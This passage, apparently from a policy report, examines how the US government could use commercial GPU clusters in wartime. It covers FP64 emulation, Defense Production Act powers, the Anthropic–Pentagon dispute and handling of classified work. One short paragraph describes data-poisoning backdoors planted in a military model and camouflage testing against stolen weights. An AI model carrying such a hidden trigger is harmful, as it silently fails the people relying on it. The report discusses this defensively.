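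More detail makes the problem worse. If engineers make the cells in a three-dimensional simulation of an explosion ten times smaller in each direction, they need 1,000 times as many cells and time steps about ten times shorter. Even a machine with 1,000 times the chips would therefore take about ten times as long. The Next Platform's *Nuclear Weapons Drove Supercomputing, And May Now Drive It Into The Clouds* quotes the National Academies as concluding that a simulation now taking several weeks would take a year or more at that level of detail. A borrowed cluster would be more useful for running hundreds of moderately detailed simulations at once, each with slightly different assumptions.

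The software is also a problem. Each GPU maker has its own programming language, and the National Academies found that moving a code between makers, or even between generations from one maker, can mean rewriting it. El Capitan uses AMD chips, while most large American clusters for rent use Nvidia's or the cloud companies' own. (Many weapons codes are also secret, so most commercial buildings could not run them anyway.)

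### Building 64-bit answers from 8-bit pieces

Software can make up for some of the missing FP64 through emulation, which assembles precise results from the low-precision arithmetic that AI chips do fastest. The main method, the Ozaki scheme, speeds up matrix multiplication (multiplying two tables of numbers) in four steps.

1. Scale the numbers. The program finds the largest entry in each row of the first table and each column of the second, and lines up the other entries with it.
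2. Split each number into pieces short enough for 8-bit arithmetic.
3. Multiply the pieces on the chip's matrix units, which add up the products in a wider format so that no digits are lost.
4. Recombine the partial results by shifting each one to its proper place and adding them in FP64.

Schoolchildren do long multiplication in much the same way. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 by multiplying only two-digit numbers, a child could split the first into 12 and 34 and the second into 56 and 78. Multiplying each part of the first by each part of the second gives 672, 936, 1,904 and 2,652. The first product is in ten-thousands, the middle two are in hundreds and the last is in units, so they add up to 6,720,000 + 284,000 + 2,652 = 7,006,652, the exact answer.

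An FP64 number has 53 binary digits, which fit into seven 8-bit pieces. If the program skips the products too small to matter, it needs 28 low-precision multiplications to replace one FP64 multiplication. Earlier versions used eight pieces and 36 multiplications. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers at Nvidia removed one piece by not storing a plus or minus sign in every piece. This method saves time only if 8-bit arithmetic is well over 28 times faster than FP64. It is about 125 times faster on the B200 and nearly 4,000 times faster on the B300.

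A newer version, Ozaki II, works with remainders. The remainders from dividing by 7, 11 and 13 are enough to identify any whole number from 0 to 1,000. For 12 they are 5, 1 and 12, and for 34 they are 6, 1 and 8. Multiplying the matching remainders and dividing each product by the same divisor again leaves 2, 1 and 5. The only number in the range with those remainders is 408, which is 12 × 34. Real programs use about 16 divisors close to 255, so 8-bit integer arithmetic needs only about 16 multiplications.

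Emulation takes more work when a table mixes very large and very small numbers. If one entry in a row is a billion times bigger than another, the program needs about four more pieces to keep all the digits of the smaller one. In the worst case, the pieces together would have to hold about 2,100 binary digits. Nvidia's software therefore checks the tables first and switches to native FP64 if emulation would be too slow or unsafe. Switching slows a B200 only slightly, but a B300 drops to about 1.3 teraflops.

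Emulation works well on suitable jobs. Schwarz and colleagues used it to speed up matrix multiplication by 2.3 times on Nvidia's GB200, which uses B200-generation chips, and by 13.2 times on a server card with very little native FP64. Nvidia's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS* reports a test on the same kind of card with Quantum Espresso, which calculates the properties of materials from the behaviour of their electrons. The whole program ran 1.5 times faster, or nearly three times faster when the engineers kept fewer digits, and the answers still agreed to 12 decimal digits.

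Those are a vendor's tests of its own product, but engineers at its competitor AMD also found large gains. In *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) measured a B300-generation chip. Emulation raised its speed on large tables from 1.1 teraflops to 74, which is above the H100's rated peak.

### Can emulation replace native FP64?

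The disagreement is mainly about how much of physics can be turned into matrix multiplication. Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs Japan's main public supercomputing centre, thinks a great deal of it can. Matsuoka (2026) argues in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* that 8-bit arithmetic could do most of the matrix work in the main kinds of scientific calculation, with FP64 accuracy. In many physics codes, the arithmetic circuits sit idle while waiting for data. If a program splits and recombines the numbers inside the chip, without sending the pieces out to memory, the extra arithmetic can fit into that waiting time and add almost nothing to the running time.

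Matsuoka's evidence is a mathematical model that adds up the time emulation spends on extra multiplications, extra memory traffic, splitting numbers and recombining them. In the model, the workloads studied run about as fast on the newer chips as on an H100, or faster. The paper also gives exceptions. The three-dimensional Fourier transform, which many physics codes use, would take five to seven times as long on a B300 as it would if memory bandwidth were the only limit. Calculations on tables that are mostly zeros still run faster in native FP64, because splitting the numbers takes too long. Earlier versions of the model left out the splitting time until Nvidia engineers pointed out the omission. Measurements of complete programs are due in a later part.

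Świrydowicz and colleagues profiled 47 configurations of eleven existing applications and benchmarks on AMD's own chips, covering neutron transport, shock waves, heat flow and the motion of atoms, among other things. Matrix multiplication was not the main part of the work in ten of the eleven, so speeding it up would help them little. They estimate that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing. They also tested the idea that FP64 speed hardly matters because memory is the bottleneck. Of 131 separate calculations, about 50 that are limited by memory on AMD's chip would be limited by arithmetic on a Rubin, because Rubin's memory is so much faster relative to its FP64 arithmetic.

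They also found a way to make Ozaki II inaccurate. They multiplied each column of one table by a random power of two and divided the matching row of the other table by the same number. In exact arithmetic, these changes cancel out. Native FP64 gave the same answer as before, but the emulated answers got worse as the powers grew, and were badly wrong once the factors reached about 2³⁴, or 17 billion. A weapons simulation might well contain numbers that far apart, since cold metal can sit beside extremely hot plasma. The test used a research library without Nvidia's safety checks, which are meant to catch such cases.

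Emulation did give identical answers, bit for bit, on three different GPUs, while native FP64 answers varied slightly. This consistency would help a laboratory that had to move a code between clusters. Emulation's memory use is a more serious drawback. In the largest test, two tables and their product took 37.5 gigabytes natively and up to 120 with emulation, and a B200 ran out of memory.

AMD has an interest in the outcome because it plans to sell the MI430X, a chip with strong native FP64 that the paper recommends by name. But the paper is equally critical of AMD's AI chip, the MI455X, which has only 5 teraflops of FP64. In a survey, Agullo and colleagues from many institutions also conclude that emulation works best on large, dense tables and is much less attractive where memory is the limit.

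The two papers address partly different questions. Matsuoka describes what programmers could achieve with carefully rewritten software, while the AMD engineers describe codes as they are now and time only standard matrix multiplication. Matsuoka may well be right about the long run, but in a war the state would have to use the codes it already had, so the AMD result is the better guide. Some materials programs could move to a borrowed B300 cluster quickly and run well. Airflow codes would gain little from emulation, and a weapons code that simulates several kinds of physics would speed up only in parts.

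### What the weapons laboratories are buying

The laboratories know their own codes, so their purchases are a useful check on the points above. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, says Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build two machines for Los Alamos, called Mission and Vision, with Nvidia's Vera processors and Rubin GPUs (NNSA, 2026). Mission is for nuclear weapons work, and Vision, according to the Albuquerque Journal, is for AI research, including large general-purpose models.

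Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026) describes the three parts planned for Mission. Ranger, which will run the most complex three-dimensional weapons simulations, will have no GPUs. The laboratory expects it to run existing codes more than three times faster than the present machine, Crossroads, with little more than recompiling. Sandstone will use Rubin GPUs to train AI models and run moderately detailed simulations. The laboratory expects it to be 13 times faster than Crossroads on simulations that involve only one kind of physics. Starlight will link Rubin GPUs in groups of 72, mainly to run large AI models.

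Los Alamos trusts AI chips with much of its simulation, but not with the hardest part. China also uses ordinary processors for physics. Its LineShine, which replaced El Capitan as the top-ranked supercomputer in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflops, has no GPUs either.

Under Mission's timetable, Ranger and Sandstone are due to be delivered in September 2027, and classified work is due to start in March 2028. The timetable allows about six months between delivery and the start of that work, even though the laboratory helped design the machine and will install it in its own buildings.

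The laboratories worry that chip makers no longer have much reason to serve them. The National Academies warned in 2023 that hardware companies were concentrating on cloud computing and AI, which overlap only in part with weapons work, and that one day no company might take the financial risk of building the next weapons supercomputer. Los Alamos has worked with Nvidia and others on chip designs since 2014, when shrinking transistors was no longer bringing easy gains in speed. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026), the laboratory's chief architect, Galen Shipman, described the needs they worked on as "largely unmet". These needs include fast memory for each processor core and good handling of irregular programs.

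Two machines are now on order, and Rubin has recovered most of the FP64 performance that the B300 lost, so the worst has not happened. But AI buyers are crowding out science. Only 27 new machines joined the November 2026 ranking of the top 500 supercomputers, the fewest since the list began in 1993, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The list's organisers blame AI companies' purchases of memory and other parts, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026).

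### AI models in place of simulation

A neural network can sometimes replace part of a simulation. Engineers run the full simulation many times with different inputs and train the network on the results. The trained network, called a surrogate, then predicts the result for a new input in a small fraction of the time, using the low-precision arithmetic that AI chips do best.

Surrogates are most useful where a rough answer is enough. A missile designer could use one to sort through 10,000 fin shapes and then simulate only the best 20 in full. A surrogate can also replace one slow part of a larger calculation, or supply a first guess for a conventional program to improve. Agullo and colleagues suggest using surrogates, like other low-precision methods, in the stages of a calculation that can tolerate errors.

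The simplest way to validate a surrogate is to hold back some of the simulation results during training and test how well it predicts them. This works only for inputs similar to the training data. A surrogate trained only on speeds up to Mach 2 may give a badly wrong answer with high confidence at Mach 5, and testing it on the held-back results won't reveal the error.

A stronger method checks every answer against the physics. The program puts the surrogate's answer into the original equations and measures the mismatch between the two sides. A conventional solver then corrects the answer repeatedly until the mismatch is small enough. If the surrogate's answer is poor, the solver takes longer, but the final answer still meets the same standard. Świrydowicz and colleagues also recommend keeping a conventional correction step. The correction may still need FP64, so the cluster cannot do without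 FP64 entirely.

A result can satisfy the equations even if the equations don't describe the real object accurately. Airflow engineers can check their results against wind tunnel data or test flights, but nuclear weapons designers have to rely on old test records and experiments on parts of a weapon, without new explosions. If the simulation is wrong about how an ageing material behaves, a surrogate trained on it will reproduce the error.

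## Getting priority or control over private compute

A planner who has found a cluster with suitable chips still has to get access to it from a company that is probably already running it near full capacity. The US government has several ways to do this, and the more forceful ones generally have a weaker legal basis.

| Route | Legal basis | Main past use | Does it reach rented computing and AI models? |
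|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | Normal purchasing law | Most military cloud and AI services | Yes, on terms the company accepts |
| Priority order | Defense Production Act, 50 U.S.C. 4511(a)(1) | Routine defence purchases, including software | Yes, for services the company already sells |
| Allocation of capacity | Defense Production Act, 50 U.S.C. 4511(a)(2) | Metals in the Korean War, medical supplies in the pandemic | Probably, but it is untested |
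| Compelled change to a service | A disputed reading of the same section | A threat against Anthropic in 2026 | Doubtful, especially for retraining a model |
| Seizure | No general law since 1953 | Steel mills in 1952, until the Supreme Court stopped it | Not without a new law, apart from narrow exceptions |

### Is the Defense Production Act in force?

As of December 5, 2026, the Defense Production Act is in force, but only until December 11. Most of it has always been temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records that Congress moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026. Palmer (2026) proposed extending it to September 2031 in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, but Congress instead added ten weeks through a stopgap spending law. The Senate's text of that law, in the Appropriations Committee's *Division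 B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), replaces September 30 with December 11, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the authorities that the signed version extended.

Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits* reports that negotiators are working on another stopgap that would last until late March, but the parties still disagree about the war with Iran. A deal might not include the Act.

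The Defense Production Act has lapsed before. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) notes that it expired in October 1990 and that Congress renewed it only in August 1991, backdating the renewal. The whole Gulf War took place during the lapse. The government kept military orders moving under older laws, which cover goods made for the armed forces. Those laws would help less with computing, because renting time on a cluster is a service.

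In 2026 the Trump administration has mostly used the Act to spend money and bring companies together, neither of which compels companies to do anything. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund that has paid for pipelines, coal plants and power lines, on the grounds that energy supply is essential to national defence. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that in June the president also opened the way for voluntary agreements among munitions makers. Cloud companies could use a similar voluntary agreement to settle in advance which of them would give up capacity.

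### Ordinary contracts

The military can get computing capacity through an ordinary contract without using emergency powers. But it must then wait for free capacity like any other customer, and the company can refuse the work or attach conditions. In July 2025, for example, the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic, whose terms ruled out some military uses.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to end such conditions in January 2026. He ordered officials to ensure within 180 days that all Pentagon contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". Renting only GPUs raises fewer such problems, because the data center's owner isn't supplying a model that might refuse a task. The military can load its own software, including AI models that anyone may download and run.

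### A priority order on a busy cluster

Under 50 U.S.C. 4511(a), the president can require work on defence contracts to "take priority over performance under any other contract or order" and can require any capable company to accept such a contract. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this power the Act's workhorse and notes that the government regularly uses it to buy software and IT services. The power clearly covers time on a commercial cluster, and it would also let the government get access to an existing AI model ahead of other customers.

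Suppose a cloud company has rented 100,000 GPUs to an AI developer for a 90-day training run. Halfway through, the Pentagon places a priority order for 20,000 GPUs for 60 days.

The cloud company rents out GPUs as a business, so it has no easy grounds to refuse the order. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, it needs to rearrange its schedule only if it cannot otherwise meet the delivery date, so it would look for idle GPUs first. If it found none, it could choose which ordinary customer to displace, but it could not displace a government order with the same priority rating.

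If the company chose the AI developer, the developer would have to save its progress, stop the run and restart it on 80,000 GPUs. At best, the speed would fall in proportion to the number of chips. The remaining 45 days of work would then take 56, and the model would be 11 days late. An order for the whole cluster would stop the run for two months.

The Pentagon pays the cloud company. The Act forbids the company to charge more for a priority order than for comparable business, so at an assumed market price of $2 per GPU-hour, the bill would be about $58 million. The developer might pay about the same rent as before, because it would use the same number of GPU-hours over a longer period. The Pentagon doesn't compensate the developer for the delay, which is its main loss.

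The developer could sue the cloud company for breach of contract, but it would probably lose. Section 4557 of the same title protects companies from damages for anything that results from obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This section doesn't expire with the rest. In 1976 a federal appeals court applied the protection even to delays caused by informal military requests for priority. The case concerned airliners that McDonnell Douglas had delivered late to Eastern Air Lines during the Vietnam War.

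The developer could instead sue the government, but two old Supreme Court cases suggest that its chance of compensation depends on what it has rented. In the First World War, the government took a steel company's entire output, including steel that a firm called Omnia had a contract to buy. The Court refused Omnia compensation in 1923 because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. In 1931, however, the Court compensated International Paper, which had lost its water supply when the government took all of a power company's output, because the paper company had a property right in the water. A developer that leases the building and the machines would have a better claim than one that buys computing by the hour, which is in much the same position as Omnia.

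The cloud company could also challenge the order itself. Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which it can do within days.

The regulations also let companies refuse some priority orders, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A company can turn down an order for a service it doesn't perform, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. It can also refuse to supply something it produces only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. Meta's advertising clusters would fit that description if Meta had rented none of them out. This makes the capacity that the country could most easily spare the hardest to get with a priority order.

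### Allocating capacity

The same section lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever way national defence requires. The Act's definition of facilities covers nearly every kind of building, so it should include data centers. The regulations provide for three types of allocation order, and each has an obvious use for computing:

- A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for defence orders that have not arrived yet. Cloud companies might have to keep a tenth of their GPUs available, for instance.
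- A directive makes a company take a particular action or stop one. The government could use it to halt a training run.
- An allotment limits how much of something a company may use for a given purpose, such as the number of GPU-hours that go to choosing advertisements.

An allocation order might therefore reach Meta's clusters where a priority order could not. During the Korean War, the government used the allocation power to divide aluminium, copper and other materials between military and civilian factories, much as production boards had done in the Second World War. It used the Act again during the coronavirus pandemic to redirect medical supplies. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court, found that the allocation power was otherwise barely used after Korea. Rozenshtein reports that Baker described its wording as the sort that government lawyers "sneak into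 legislation when no one is watching".

Before the government can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the Act requires the president to find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military cannot otherwise get enough of it without seriously disrupting civilian supply. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would add a time limit of one year, with a single extension of up to 180 days. Both the Act's restriction and the bill refer to "material", which would include GPUs sold by a company. They might not protect customers who rent GPUs by the hour, because rental is a service.

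No court has ruled on an allocation order for computing. The law is worded broadly enough that the government would probably win a court challenge during a major war, at least while the fighting lasted. An order to stop a commercial training run during a small, distant conflict would be harder to defend.

### Making a company change what it sells

In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude model without restrictions on military use. Under President Biden, the government had taken the much milder step of using the Act's information-gathering power to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests. A planner could use that power to find out which chips each cluster has.

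Rozenshtein separates two demands that Hegseth might have made. The milder one is for the same model under a contract without the restrictions. The government could argue that this is an existing product on different terms, and the Act lets the president set conditions when allocating services. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the product and it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

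The harsher demand would be to retrain Claude to remove the limits built into the model. This looks much more like ordering a new product. Some government agencies believe they can force companies to make things they don't normally sell, but Baker argues that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. The Supreme Court has recently been sceptical when the government claims broad powers under vague laws. Forced retraining might also violate the company's freedom of speech, if courts treat decisions about a model's behaviour as a kind of editing.

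The closest precedent for forcing a company to retrain an AI model is the FBI's attempt to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A New York magistrate judge refused the request in 2016, finding that Congress had not granted such a power. The FBI was relying on a much vaguer law than the Defense Production Act, so the government would start from a stronger position under that act. Retraining would still be difficult to compel, because the company's engineers would have to do it and outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had done their best.

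Physical conversion raises the same legal question. A cloud company that rents out GPUs over the internet doesn't normally sell an isolated, guarded building run by staff with security clearances. It could argue that an order to provide one goes beyond giving priority to an existing service. The government would probably have to offer to pay for the conversion.

### Seizure and the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court rejected the seizure by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman the authority for it.

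The Defense Production Act contained a requisition title at the time, but Truman had not used it. His lawyers said its procedure was too cumbersome for the emergency. The Court therefore did not strike that title down, and it remained law until Congress let it lapse in 1953, as Neenan and Nicastro record.

Congress could pass a new seizure law. In March 1942, less than four months after the United States entered the Second World War, it expanded the armed forces' powers to acquire private property. China's mobilisation law already provides for requisitioning civilian property, so its planners would not have to wait for new legislation.

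A few narrower American laws are still in force. Some allow the president to take over a factory that refuses a compulsory defence order, but Congress wrote them for manufacturers of goods, and a cloud company could argue that it doesn't make goods. The government can also take land and buildings through a court process called condemnation. Either way, the Constitution requires it to pay the owner fair compensation.

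Seizing a cluster might not gain the government much anyway. Truman's order left the steel companies' own managers running the mills, and a seized cluster would also depend on the engineers who already worked there. Owning the machines also wouldn't give the government the right to run every model stored on them. If it took over Colossus 2, for example, Anthropic would still own Claude.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

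The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best recent test of how far a company can limit military use of its technology. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and later received a version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms let them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

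In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be disastrous. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

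The Pentagon did not want a supplier to have a veto over its lawful actions, and it did not want software that might refuse a request in combat. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

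Those threats were hard to reconcile, because the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the label treated it as a danger. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth chose the label. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban would have covered Amazon, a Pentagon contractor that supplies Anthropic with computing at New Carlisle. A ban like that could cut a company off from its clusters even if the government never ordered any GPUs.

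### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in California on August 27, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. The judge found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, mostly written afterwards. Its main security argument was that Anthropic could secretly interfere with Claude after delivery, but the government dropped this claim because Anthropic has no such access. The judge also noted that the Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic immediately after calling it a risk.

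On September 25 Anthropic lost its other case, in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The judges voted two to one to uphold its exclusion from Pentagon supply chains under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges found two pieces of evidence sufficient: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The majority did not require malicious intent, but the dissenting judge thought the 2018 law required it.

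Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority was concerned that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send out updates. The law firm doubts that this reasoning has a clear limit, since almost any supplier can alter or withdraw its product. It asks whether a cloud company would become a risk by warning that it will cut off service if the government doesn't pay.

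The California ruling is more convincing about why the government acted. If officials feared sabotage, it is hard to see why they kept using the product and discussing new ones. The refused questions are also weak evidence, because the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. But the Pentagon's more modest concern about reliability has some merit, because a commander doesn't want to discover during a battle that the supplier considers an operation outside the contract.

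The D.C. Circuit's deference matters more to a wartime planner than its view of Claude. When the court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A company challenging an allocation order in wartime could expect similar reasoning.

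On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former security officials supported Anthropic, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence. They warned that developers will avoid adopting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a ban (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). In the latest known step, on November 18, the government urged the court to deny the rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

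For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its own supply chain, and some contractors may have to report where they use Claude and remove it from military work. The broader ban on doing business with Anthropic remains unlawful under the California ruling.

### Replacing a supplier in wartime

The designation forced the Pentagon to replace a working system and gave it no computing power. The war with Iran began the day after Hegseth's deadline. The government required Anthropic to keep providing it with Claude for up to six months, even while other contractors could not use it. By May the Pentagon had expanded its classified AI work to eight companies, and the move to other suppliers was due to finish by October 2026. The NSA's continued use of an advanced Anthropic model suggests that an agency with a difficult technical job could not easily find a substitute.

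OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's main demand in an agreement, announced just after Anthropic's deadline, that allows its models to be used for all lawful purposes. The contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and OpenAI later added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. These limits stay close to what the law and the Pentagon's rules already require, whereas Anthropic wanted to prohibit some uses that might be legal.

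OpenAI also kept some practical control, because it runs the models in the cloud with its own safety filters. Anthropic had less practical control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov or enforce its restrictions by technical means. If the Pentagon broke the terms, Anthropic could complain or sue, but it could not switch the model off.

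National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that the government is using. A supplier can meet this requirement for a model by handing over a copy that runs on government machines. The requirement would be harder to meet for a rented cluster, because the owner's staff control the power, the cooling and the administrator accounts. If the rule applied to rented clusters, the government would have to put its own people in the control room or have a second site ready to take over.

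### Clusters on foreign soil

The Defense Production Act exists to direct American industry, as Neenan and Nicastro explain, but an order to an American cloud company might still affect its clusters abroad. The company's head office usually controls the software that assigns jobs to machines, so staff in Seattle could, in principle, move customers off a cluster in Ireland and give the capacity to the Pentagon.

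However, the country where the cluster is located can object, and it has more direct means of enforcement. Its government could order the local subsidiary to keep serving local hospitals and banks, send police to the building, or cut off the electricity. The company would then face conflicting orders from two governments, and the local one could arrest the company's staff.

The protection against lawsuits also works poorly abroad. Section 4557 binds American courts, but a German customer who lost computing time to an American priority order could sue in Germany, where a judge might not accept the order as an excuse. The Pentagon has arrangements with more than a dozen allies that let each side ask for priority from the other's industry, but foreign companies mostly take part voluntarily.

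An ally that supported the war might hand over a cluster faster than an American court could decide a lawsuit, but a neutral country might refuse to allow any military work on its territory for fear of becoming a target. Planners should therefore count foreign clusters separately and include only those whose host governments have agreed to their use.

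## Using commercial clusters without putting secrets on them

The quickest way to use a commercial cluster in a war is to leave the building as it is and run only work that contains no secrets. The government needs a contract or a priority order, and people to separate out the work that does contain secrets. But much of what a military would most urgently want to run involves secrets.

### Sorting the work

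The Pentagon's Impact Levels set out which data may go on which cloud. IL2 covers information cleared for public release and some other low-risk material, according to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*. IL4 and IL5 add "controlled unclassified information", which still needs protection, and IL6 is for secret data. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its ordinary data centers in the eastern and western United States are approved for IL2. It runs a separate government cloud for IL4 and IL5, and another, the Secret Region, for IL6.

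| Work | What makes it more or less sensitive | Where it may run |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model on commercial satellite pictures | Anyone can buy the pictures | Ordinary commercial cluster |
| Testing open-source software for flaws | The code is public, but a list of unrepaired flaws would help an enemy | Ordinary commercial cluster, with the results kept somewhere safer |
| Planning routine supplies | The records give away stocks and movements | Government cloud at IL5 |
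| Sifting intercepts | They give away whom an agency can listen to, and how | Classified chips |
| Drawing up target lists | They give away what the military is about to attack | Classified chips |

Supply planning is unclassified, but it can't run on any rented cluster. A cluster owner without approval above IL2 can take only the first two kinds of work in the table.

The military can do a lot below the secret level. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) reports that nine writers in the army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil, which runs at IL5, to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. That comparison comes from the Pentagon's own testimony to Congress. A real war plan could not go on the platform because it would be secret. Pentagon officials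 also don't intend to use the platform's models for combat, and navy rules prohibit putting personal or medical information on it.

Unclassified work can also be slow. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription could achieve as much as four hours on government systems. This was partly because other software could not connect to GenAI.mil. A planner who borrows a cluster should therefore give military programmers direct access to it, not just a chat window.

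Somebody also has to decide which documents may leave classified systems. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a pilot programme that will use AI to manage classification, and in its memo it blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). Such a tool could speed up the sorting considerably. But it has to read each document before anyone knows whether the document is harmless, so it has to run on chips cleared for classified material.

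### Training outside, running inside

A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights. A military can train a model on an open cluster with unclassified data and then carry the file into a classified network:

1. Engineers train the model on the commercial cluster and test it there.
2. They record a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file.
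3. Staff copy the file onto a new drive, scan it for malicious software and check the fingerprint. Instead of a drive, they can use a data diode, a device that passes data in only one direction.
4. Technicians load the model onto GPUs inside the classified network, and the drive stays there.

Moving a public file into a secret network reveals no secrets, but a drive taken back out might carry some. An NSA policy (2019) therefore bars staff from using storage media labelled for a more restricted system in a less restricted one.

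With this approach, the classified network needs enough GPUs to run the model but not to train it. If training a large model took 50,000 GPUs for 90 days, it would use 4.5 million GPU-days. Running the model on 500 classified GPUs for a year would use about 180,000 GPU-days, or 4% as much. The file is easy to move, since a model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up one terabyte and fits on a single drive. A company will usually have done most of the training already for its civilian customers, so the military would need the open cluster only for some extra training.

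Commercial models already run on classified networks, where other companies supply the secure computing. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude reached these networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and AWS, whose software platforms and cloud services hosted it. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, and the defence contractor Leidos plan to run CoreWeave's AI cloud in data centers accredited as SCIFs, the standard for the most sensitive intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*).

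The model has to run on classified chips because it must read the secrets to be useful. When it summarises an intercepted call, both the call and the summary are in the GPU's memory. The need for classified chips therefore grows with the number of analysts and the hours of recordings, and training the model on commercial clusters doesn't reduce it. Such training also wouldn't have eased the spy agencies' shortage of chips for running the newest versions of ChatGPT.

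Training a military model on a commercial cluster also carries risks. An attacker can use the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior such as ignoring any vehicle with a certain pattern on its roof, and a malware scan won't find it. An enemy who steals the weights can test camouflage against the model until some version goes undetected. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs security agencies to work with companies on protecting advanced models and the data centers that hold them, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). A military model needs that protection before training starts, since nobody can recall a stolen copy.

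### How secrets get out anyway

An agency's use of an open cluster can give away secrets even if every file on it is unclassified. Suppose analysts search an archive of commercial satellite pictures for the same bridge forty times in one night. Anyone can buy the pictures, but the interest in that bridge may reveal a planned attack. The cloud company's staff or a hacker might see the searches in the company's logs. Encryption would hide the words of each search, but not a sudden jump in use by one headquarters. The safest remedy is to copy the whole archive into the classified network and search it there, which again takes classified chips.

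The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that, according to former intelligence officials, agencies could get around the chip shortage by working on certain problems on unclassified networks, but doing so might expose classified information.

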